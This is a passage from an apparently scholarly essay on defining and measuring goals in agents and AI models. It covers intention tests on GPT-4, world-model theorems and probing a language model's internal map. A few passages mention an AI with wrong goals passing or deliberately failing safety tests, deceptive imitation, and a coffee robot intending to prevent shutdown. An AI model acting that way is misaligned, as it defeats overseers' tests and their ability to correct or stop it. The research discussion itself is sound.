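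The conflict between *Utility Engineering* and *Incoherent Values?* is harder to explain in this way, because both test whether stated preferences are consistent and they use many of the same outcomes. Their results may conflict because three outcomes drawn at random from 500 are usually far apart in value, so a model can avoid cyclic preferences with only a rough ranking. Putting seven versions of one outcome in order requires a much finer ranking. Larger models might be better at rough ranking but no better at fine ranking.

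The two studies also tested different models. Mazeika and colleagues compared 23 models of widely varying ability. Many of the models Ajayi and colleagues tested are more recent, and developers may have trained the smaller ones to imitate larger ones, which would make size a poor guide to what a model has learnt. Giving both tests to the same models would show whether the disagreement comes from the tests or from the models.

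Researchers also disagree about whether these preferences guide what models do. Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models usually name their highest-ranked option when they answer freely, and see this as a sign that the models use their utilities to make decisions. Zhou and Ackerman argue that we cannot assume such preferences motivate a model's work. The finding by Mazeika and colleagues does not refute this, because a free answer, such as naming a painting to save from an imaginary fire, is still a stated preference. A stronger test would be to give a model control of something it has said it values, as part of a longer task, and check whether it gives up anything else to protect it.

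## Goals as inner states

Mentalistic accounts hold that a goal is an inner state that causes what an agent does, so a central question for them is whether a language model's preferences cause its behaviour. One way to find out is to offer the model something it says it values and check whether it then works harder.

### Desires as causes

In 1963 the philosopher Donald Davidson argued that a person's reasons for an action are also causes of it. Suppose Mr Jones wants green grass and also wants to annoy his neighbour, who hates the sound of the sprinkler. Either desire would be enough to make him water the lawn, but one morning he does it only for the sake of the grass. Although both desires would justify the watering, only his desire for green grass explains it. On Davidson's view, that is because only this desire caused him to water the lawn.

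Changing Mr Jones's circumstances would not easily reveal whether one desire or both moved him that morning, because he would respond in the same ways in either case. If the neighbour moved away, Mr Jones would still water the grass for its own sake, and if the grass no longer needed water, he would still water it to annoy the neighbour. On a behavioural account, either there is no difference between the two cases, or the difference lies in details such as whether he glances at the neighbour's window.

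Mentalistic accounts can also distinguish goals from the other useful effects of behaviour. Castelfranchi, in *Purposiveness of Human Behavior*, uses "goal" only for an objective that a mind represents and that controls behaviour from within. He uses "function" for an effect that reinforces or selects a behaviour or feature, usually without anyone intending it. Thick fur has the function of keeping an animal warm, but the animal doesn't need to represent warmth to grow it. An account that makes this distinction doesn't need a time limit on adaptation to avoid counting evolutionary adaptation as the animal's own.

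A third advantage is that looking inside a system may reveal goals that its behaviour hides. Arghal and colleagues point out that an AI system with the wrong goals might behave well, or fail a safety test on purpose, because doing so serves those goals. Someone who defines goals by behaviour can reply that such a system would behave differently if it had nothing to gain from pretending. But an experimenter may not be able to create those circumstances convincingly, and would then have good reason to look inside.

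Economists have had a similar debate. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism Versus Behaviourism in Economics*, describe behaviourism as the view that preferences and beliefs only redescribe what people do, and note that it remains influential in revealed preference theory. On this view, a shopper's ranking of apples and pears is a summary of their purchases. Dietrich and List defend the opposite view, that preferences are as real as electrons, which can't be observed directly either. The purchases are then evidence of a ranking that the shopper has independently of them. Dietrich and List also reject the proposal to explain choices by brain processes rather than mental states.

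*Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* objects that mentalism of this kind is hard to distinguish from its rival. Functionalists define a mental state by its role, meaning its causes and effects. If wanting pears is whatever state makes someone buy pears in the right conditions, then saying that a shopper wants pears describes how they would respond to those conditions. The paper argues that functionalist hypotheses therefore amount to hypotheses about dispositions to turn inputs into outputs. This objection is strongest if a state's role consists only of its links to inputs and outputs. A functionalist who also counts the links between inner states can still distinguish two people who would make the same purchases for different reasons.

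### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett takes a position between these views. One could in principle predict a chess program's next move by calculating the currents in its chips or working through its code. It is much easier to assume that the program wants to win and look for a good move. Dennett calls this last approach the intentional stance. It means treating a system as having beliefs and desires, working out what it should do given those, and predicting that it will do that.

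Like a behaviourist, Dennett doesn't require anyone to find a desire inside the system, but he still explains behaviour with beliefs and desires rather than with rules that link stimuli to responses. Rajcic and Søgaard contrast this with Davidson's view that reasons belong to the agent and cause its actions. Under the intentional stance, a reason is the best explanation someone could give, and several explanations may be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context. For the morning when Mr Jones had two desires and acted on one, neither desire would be a better explanation by Dennett's test unless one predicted something the other did not.

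### A lookup table and a paralysed person

In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person in separate rooms. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes an imaginary machine that passes the test by looking up its answers. Its programmers have stored every possible conversation of a certain length in which the machine's side sounds sensible. After each message from the judge, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and sends the next line. Block argues that this machine behaves as an intelligent person would but is not intelligent. He concludes that intelligence must depend partly on how a system produces its behaviour.

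A similar table could list a move for every arrangement of ice and cheese in the mouse's maze. A robot mouse that followed it would switch direction whenever a mouse that wanted cheese would. Both mice must have the same goal under a behavioural account that covers everything an agent would do, but a mentalistic account allows for the robot mouse to want nothing.

One reply is to accept the first conclusion. Block anticipated that functionalists might do this, on the grounds that inner differences are irrelevant if they affect neither actual nor potential behaviour. The reply seems easier to accept for goals than for intelligence. Someone who needs to predict where the robot mouse will go next can assume that it wants cheese without making the prediction worse.

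Another reply is that no such machine could exist. If a judge could choose from 1,000 messages at each of 50 turns, the table would need to cover 10¹⁵⁰ sequences of messages, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. The table would also fail some behavioural tests. If a judge asked about this morning's news, the answer would be a guess its programmers had made in advance. Like a policy that no longer changes after training, the table adapts only if its makers are counted as part of the system. These replies show that observers in a varied world are unlikely to mistake a real lookup table for an agent, but not that an impossibly large one would have goals.

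Conversely, a person can have a goal without any corresponding behaviour. Someone who is completely paralysed may still want a glass of water. The usual behavioural reply is that they would reach for the glass if they could. But this seems true because they already want the water, so the desire explains what they would do, rather than the reverse. And if the only cure for the paralysis also stopped the person feeling thirsty, they would not reach for the glass once cured, even though they want the water now. One could specify a cure that changes only the ability to move, but this amounts to requiring that the desire stay the same.

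I think this is the harder case for a behavioural definition, because such people exist. It is less of a problem for behavioural tests, because an experimenter can give the person another way to respond, such as a device that turns brain signals into choices on a screen. Whether using the device counts as observing behaviour or looking inside the person depends on where one draws the boundary of the system.

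### Whether to define goals by inner structure

Two AI safety researchers, Adam Shimi and Richard Ngo, disagreed about similar cases in an online exchange. Shimi argued that people ask whether an AI system is goal-directed in order to predict how safe and useful it will be, and that both depend only on its behaviour. Two systems that behave alike in every situation should therefore count as equally goal-directed, even if one of them is a huge lookup table. On this view, a system's code can help us work out how goal-directed it is, but the definition of goal-directedness should not refer to the code.

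Ngo compared goal-directedness to anger. Knowing that someone is angry helps to predict whether they will start a fight, but two equally angry people may act differently because one is tired and goes to bed. People can also pretend to be angry, or fantasise about punching someone and never do it. Ngo expected a definition based on behaviour to miss much of this. Shimi replied that if someone behaved exactly like an angry person in all situations, whether they were really angry would not matter to anyone who only wanted to predict whether they would punch someone.

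Ngo thought this comparison was too remote from anything we might encounter. He argued that, apart from infinite lookup tables, two generally intelligent systems could hardly behave alike in every situation unless they also thought in much the same way. His example was AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go by searching through many possible continuations. One of its networks plays very well without any search. Observers might struggle to tell from the moves alone whether the program was searching, but knowing this would help them predict its moves in new positions.

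Another participant found a gap in Shimi's argument. If goals cause behaviour, and behaviour determines whether a system is safe, then safety can depend only on behaviour even though goals are something other than behaviour. Shimi accepted this criticism but still wanted to give systems that behave the same way the same score.

In *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux* (2021), Shimi restated the position more modestly, as an attempt to understand the behaviours that people worry about when they call a system goal-directed. Shimi denied being a behaviourist, favoured Dennett's stance, and thought that checking a real system would probably require knowledge of its structure and training. When a reader asked about systems that imitate other behaviour to deceive, Shimi answered that such a system must eventually act on its goal to achieve it. That is probably true, but an observer who relied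 on it might discover the goal too late.

By this point the two researchers disagreed little about method, since both would use inner structure as evidence. They still disagreed about whether goals are patterns in behaviour or something that produces it. The difference matters in practice when evidence from inside a system conflicts with its behaviour in every test so far. On a behavioural account, the inner evidence is a prediction about untested situations, while on a mentalistic account it can be evidence of a goal that the system may never act on.

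### Goals as models of how the world should be

If goals are inner states, they need not take the form of utility functions. In *On Goal-Models* (February 2026), Ngo proposes replacing utility functions with "goal-models". A goal-model is the same kind of thing as a world model, but it represents how the agent wants the world to be. Ngo calls the idea inchoate, partly because he doesn't know exactly what a world model is.

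He describes utility functions as global but shallow, since they assign a number to every possible state of the world, usually based on simple features such as how much of each good people consume. Goal-models are local but deep. An architect who wants to build a great cathedral may have a detailed idea of how its parts should fit together, but no meaningful way to judge how far a given cathedral falls short, or which of two gambles between imperfect cathedrals is better. The architect still keeps moving towards the ideal, just as a rocket locked onto a target corrects its course without calculating how bad it would be to miss on each side.

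Steering of this kind works best near the goal. A student who hopes to run a large company one day must first choose between very different plans. Ngo suggests that people make such choices by trying to maintain an image of themselves, for example as a successful person, so a control process may also guide the choice of plans.

A reader of the post compared a goal-model to a computer program, and a ranking of outcomes to a table of the program's outputs. One can sometimes derive the ranking from the model, but the model also contains the reasons for it. The reader thought this would help an agent repair its goals if something those goals depended on turned out not to exist.

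Ngo's proposal suggests a test, though he does not offer one himself. An agent with a goal-model should choose consistently between outcomes close to its ideal, and less consistently between outcomes far from it. An experimenter who asked only about the distant outcomes might conclude that the agent was incoherent, even though it pursued its ideal steadily. A utility function with more noise for unfamiliar outcomes could produce the same pattern, so to distinguish the two, the experimenter would also need to know how familiar the agent was with each outcome.

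### What an agent intends

Formal work on intention connects the two kinds of account. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines the intention with which an agent acts by what would remove its reason to act. In the simplest version, an agent intends an outcome if it would lose nothing by acting differently, provided the other action were certain to lead to the same outcome.

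In their example, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose the garage is worth €6,000 to him, the insurance pays €10,000, and he doesn't care about the car. The fire then leaves him €4,000 better off.

| What happens whether or not he starts the fire | Value to Bob of starting it | Value of not starting it | Does he still have a reason to start it? |
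|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | €4,000 | €0 | Yes |
| He receives the insurance money | €4,000 | €10,000 | No |
| Alice's car is destroyed | €4,000 | €0 | Yes |

He therefore intends to collect the money but not to destroy the car. This does not make him blameless, because he knew what would happen to it. Ward and colleagues note that their definition leaves out the legal notion of indirect intent, which covers side effects that are almost certain.

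Sometimes one outcome is not enough of a reason. In another of their examples, Alice gives to charity because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and pay less tax. Suppose each benefit is worth €20 to her and the donation costs €25, so that giving leaves her €35 better off. If she could have one benefit without giving, she would gain only €20 and would still prefer to give. If she could have any two, she would gain €40 and keep her money. The full definition therefore looks for a set of outcomes *Y* and an alternative policy *π̂* such that

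expected utility under *π* ≤ expected utility under *π̂*, with *Y* fixed at the values it has under *π*

where *π* is the policy the agent actually follows. No smaller set may satisfy this condition. Each benefit belongs to one of the pairs that do, so Alice intends all three. The charity also sends her a newsletter, but adding it to a pair makes the set larger than necessary, so she doesn't intend to receive it.

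The definition also applies only to cases where the agent's action makes a difference. Ward and colleagues imagine a content recommender that wants people to keep watching. Users sometimes fall asleep with the app running, which counts as a very long viewing session. The recommender cannot cause this, so under the definition it doesn't intend it. Ward and colleagues' definition builds on 2018 work by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, which required an intended outcome to be the best one possible under the agent's policy. By that standard, the only viewing the recommender intends is by users who are asleep.

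Intended outcomes include means as well as ends. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans and to prevent anyone from switching it off, because it would skip either step if that step's result were guaranteed. An experimenter would still need something like the tests for terminal arrows to find out which outcomes the robot wants for their own sake. The definition covers only a single decision, and Ward and colleagues leave extending it to several decisions for future work. The paralysed person has no intentions in this sense, because intentions concern the reasons for an action and the person is not acting.

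### Testing intentions in AI systems

So far the definition is mentalistic, because it uses the agent's own utilities and its own beliefs about cause and effect. Ward and colleagues illustrate the role of beliefs with a philosopher's example. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, and is so nervous that he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead, but he did not intend this death, because he did not know the pedestrian was his uncle.

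They then give a behavioural version, in which an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would make the agent change its policy. An experimenter can apply this version without knowing what the agent wants or believes. They prove that it agrees with the version based on inner states if the agent chooses the best policy under every intervention, and departs from the alternative policy only when it gains by doing so.

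When Langosco and colleagues put the coin directly in front of the CoinRun agent that ignored coins, it still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for it to run there. Agents trained with coins in many places did change course, so by this definition they had intended to get the coin.

Ward and colleagues also tried the behavioural definition on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. They treated a change in the meaning of its answer as a change of policy.

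| Task | What the added text guarantees | How GPT-4 responds | Does it intend the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advise a user who may be having a heart attack and asks about aspirin | An ambulance is on its way | Recommends aspirin instead of telling the user to call for help | Yes |
| Make the user say "banana" | The user has said it | Stops hinting at the word | Yes |
| Make the user say "banana" | The user has said "apple" | Keeps hinting at a banana | No, for "apple" |
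| Translate French instructions for making an explosive | The user already knows how to make it | Refuses to translate | Yes, if taken at face value |

In another version of the banana task, the prompt stated that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 wrote that it needed to get the user to say "monkey" first, and moved on to "banana" once the user did. This matches how the definition treats means to a goal.

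The last row of the table is the most informative because its result seems wrong. Few people would conclude that GPT-4 had wanted to teach the user about explosives. Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the French text was about until the user mentioned it in English, much as Louis did not recognise his uncle. Or it may have known all along, and the new sentence led it to give more weight to avoiding harm relative to being helpful. If the second explanation is right, they think GPT-4 may have informed the user intentionally.

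A sentence that guarantees an outcome can also convey other information, and if the model changes its answer because of that information, the change will look like evidence of intention. An experimenter could check for this with a control sentence that mentions the explosive without guaranteeing that the user knows how to make it, such as a remark that the text seems to be about one. If GPT-4 refused after both sentences, its refusal would not show that it had intended to inform the user. The published demonstrations have no such controls and show only one exchange per case, so they illustrate the method but are weaker evidence of what GPT-4 intended.

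### Recovering a model of the world

Some theorems establish what an agent must have learnt, given how it behaves. The idea dates from 1970, when Roger Conant and the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby published a theorem with the slogan "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Recent authors consider the slogan much stronger than what was proved. The proof shows only that an optimal regulator can follow a fixed, non-random rule, and that rule might be to do the same thing whatever happens.

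Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, reached a firmer conclusion by looking at how an agent responds to known changes in its environment. To see how this works, suppose the floor of the mouse's maze is no longer icy, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. The experimenter announces that on a certain share of days, someone will move the cheese to the left. A mouse that wants cheese should go right as long as the cheese is there more than half the time. It will therefore switch to the left when the share of altered days passes 44%. An observer who knows the switching point can work backwards:

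chance of cheese on the right = 0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.444) = 0.9

The same method can reveal causes that the mouse never sees. Suppose two keepers take turns placing the cheese. The experimenter announces that the first keeper will always be on duty, and the switching point rises to 47%. The mouse must then be acting as if that keeper puts the cheese on the right 95% of the time. If the switching point falls to 17% when the second keeper is announced instead, the mouse must be acting as if that keeper puts it there 60% of the time. The mouse's policies therefore contain the information that the keeper affects where the cheese goes.

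Richens and Everitt's theorem extends this to every causal relationship among the variables that influence the agent's utility, in almost all cases that meet the theorem's conditions. If the agent falls slightly short of the best policy, the recovered model has errors proportional to the shortfall and may miss weak causal links. They compare the agent to a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a certain treatment. To make good decisions there without retraining, the doctor must know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms.

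The proof assumes that the observer knows the agent's utility function and that the agent's decision does not affect the environment. The second assumption holds for a medical diagnosis but not for steering a robot. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result in 2025 to sequences of decisions that do affect the environment.

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) keep the environment fixed and change the goal instead. Their agent takes a goal as input, such as reaching one state and then another, and responds with a policy. They assume that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other, and that the effects of actions do not change over time.

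Their proof uses either-or goals. Suppose the ice is back and the mouse will try to go right from the middle square 100 times. Before it starts, it has to commit to one of two aims: to arrive on the right more than *k* times, or to arrive there at most *k* times. If its moves succeed 75% of the time, a capable mouse will choose the first aim for values of *k* up to 74 and the second from 75 upwards. Its choices thus reveal the chance of slipping, even though nobody asked it to estimate that chance. In general, for a probability *P* in the true environment,

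error in the recovered probability ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*) ÷ ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)))

Here *n* is the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle. An agent with failure rate *δ* has at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance of achieving any such goal. For the mouse's ice, with a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most about 0.22 if the agent can handle goals of up to 10 steps, 0.06 for 100 steps and 0.02 for 1,000.

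Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal policy for such an agent places no useful limits on any of the probabilities. An immediate choice may show that one action is more likely to work than another, but not how likely either is to work.

In experiments with a random environment of 20 states and 5 actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's main assumption. A simplified version of the method still recovered the environment with a low average error, which fell as the agents learnt to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that cannot see everything or that act partly at random, and shows that it also holds for less general agents.

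These theorems infer a model of the world from a policy and a given goal, so they don't recover the goal itself. Inverse reinforcement learning does infer a goal, but it needs a model of the world as well as a policy. Richens and Everitt also prove that an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies for any other goal in the same environment. For example, the model that an observer extracts from a mouse that seeks cheese would be just as useful to a mouse that avoids it.

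The theorems also prove less about inner structure than the phrase "contain world models" suggests. They show that someone could calculate a model of the world from the agent's policy, but Richens and colleagues say explicitly that this does not show the agent uses one to plan. A lookup table like Block's that gave the right policy for every goal would contain a world model in the same sense. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* comes closer to a claim about inner states. It considers an agent that sees only its own history and is not told about the task or the change. Whatever such an agent learns about its environment has to be in its memory.

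Richens and colleagues' method can also recover what an agent believes, even if those beliefs are wrong. If we assume that the agent does well by the standards of its own model of the world, the method returns that model instead of the true one. But that assumption is itself mentalistic, since it requires the agent to have such a model and act largely in line with it.

### Looking for maps and plans in a language model

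Researchers can also examine a system directly to find out what it represents. Arghal and colleagues studied GPT-OSS-20B as it moved through a grid towards a goal square. They trained probes, which are small networks meant to read particular information from a model's internal activity. They used the probes to trace some of the model's wrong moves to an inaccurate internal map of the grid, and to track how its inner states changed while it reasoned.

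A probe could reconstruct about 75% of the grid's squares before the model reasoned about its next move and 60% afterwards, when the positions of the model and the goal were also harder to find. A simple linear probe reconstructed only 39% on grids where a more flexible one reconstructed about 76%, so much of the information was present in a form that the linear probe could not extract. This leaves some doubt about how much of the map was in the model and how much the flexible probe computed.

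Other probes were used to predict the model's next ten moves all at once. Their later predictions could not depend on earlier ones, which made it harder for the probes to construct a plausible route themselves.

| Moves predicted correctly from the start | Before reasoning | After reasoning | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.5% | 66.5% | 25% |
| 5 | 7.3% | Lower than before reasoning | 0.1% |

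Arghal and colleagues conclude that reasoning shifts the model's activity from the general layout and longer plans towards the next move. Larger probes did not do consistently better than smaller ones, which suggests that the probes were not simply solving the maze themselves. But random guessing is a low standard, because routes through a grid are not random. In an open grid, an agent often repeats a move several times in a row, so a probe could beat random guessing without detecting a plan. A better comparison would be with a probe that relied only on which routes were most common.

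A probe can also find information that a model never uses. To check for this, the researchers replaced some of the model's internal activity with activity from a grid where the model or the goal was in a different position. The model's moves changed only when they replaced activity in all layers at once, either where the model reads the grid or just before it gives its answer. Replacing activity in a single layer, at the positions where the probes had worked, had no effect. The probes therefore showed that the map could be read at those positions, but not that the model used it there to choose its moves. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* similarly proposes interventions to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from those with mechanisms that store and stabilise information about their goals.

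The probes decoded the location of the goal square and the moves the model was about to make. The prompt had told the model to go to that square, so its location is a fact about the grid, not evidence of what the model wants. A more direct test would use the grids with a useless key, which the model sometimes picked up. There would be evidence of an inner state that worked like a goal if the plan decoded before each run led to the key on the runs where the model went on to collect it, and if altering the activity that the plan was decoded from made the model ignore the key.

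### Whether anyone can measure goals objectively

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside a system does not avoid the problems they find with behavioural measures. Very different mechanisms can produce the same goal-directed behaviour, so a probe that works on one system may fail on another. An agent's goal may also depend partly on things outside it. They imagine a mouse that searches for cheese but is aware only of looking for something yellow, and an astronaut who thinks she is travelling to the Evening Star without knowing that it is Venus. The inner state alone might not reveal what the agent is heading for.

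Rajcic and Søgaard tested the idea of a universal probe by training up to 1,000 small networks on one of two artificial tasks, each of which involved separating two groups of points. They then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learnt. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that this might reflect a limitation of the classifiers, but they think the deeper reason is that networks do not encode goals directly.

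The experiment shows that raw weights are hard to interpret without knowing how they work together, but it does not support such a broad conclusion. A network's weights determine everything it does, so any difference in how the networks sort points must be in the weights. Someone could probably tell which task a network had learnt by running it on examples of both tasks and comparing the number of mistakes. The result also does not apply directly to the probes in the grid experiment, which read the activity of a single model and did not have to work on others.

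They also cite 2024 research in which cells in the brains of mice tracked how far the animals had progressed through a task, whatever the goal was. They infer that a mouse can reach a goal without explicitly representing it. A mentalist could reply that progress has to be towards something, but would then have to accept that the goal may be spread over the whole process rather than represented by a single state.

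Rajcic and Søgaard also see a tension in using Dennett's stance to justify measurement. If attributing a goal is only a useful way to predict behaviour, a score cannot measure a goal that the system has independently of the observer. This is part of their argument that such a score describes only a relation between the system and the framework used to study it.

The premise seems right, but a relation can still be objective. How well a straight line fits a set of points depends on both the line and the points, yet everyone who calculates the fit correctly will get the same answer. Similarly, once an experimenter has named a goal and the variables to include, anyone can measure how well that goal predicts a mouse's moves and get the same result. The observer also can't decide what the mouse will do when the cheese moves, and that behaviour distinguishes wanting cheese from wanting to be on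 the right.

Their argument is more convincing against the idea that each system has one correct description of its goal at every level of detail. Experiments may show that the mouse looking for something yellow ignores white cheese and runs to yellow wax, but they will not settle whether to say that it has been looking for cheese and making mistakes or looking for yellow things all along. That depends partly on whether one wants to explain how the mouse chooses or why it usually ends up fed.

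Rajcic and Søgaard suggest studying AI systems in realistic multi-agent simulations, without first trying to define or detect goals, and watching how patterns such as persistence develop as the constraints vary. This is still a behavioural experiment, and anyone using the results to predict what a system would do outside the simulation would have to decide which of its behaviours were likely to carry over.
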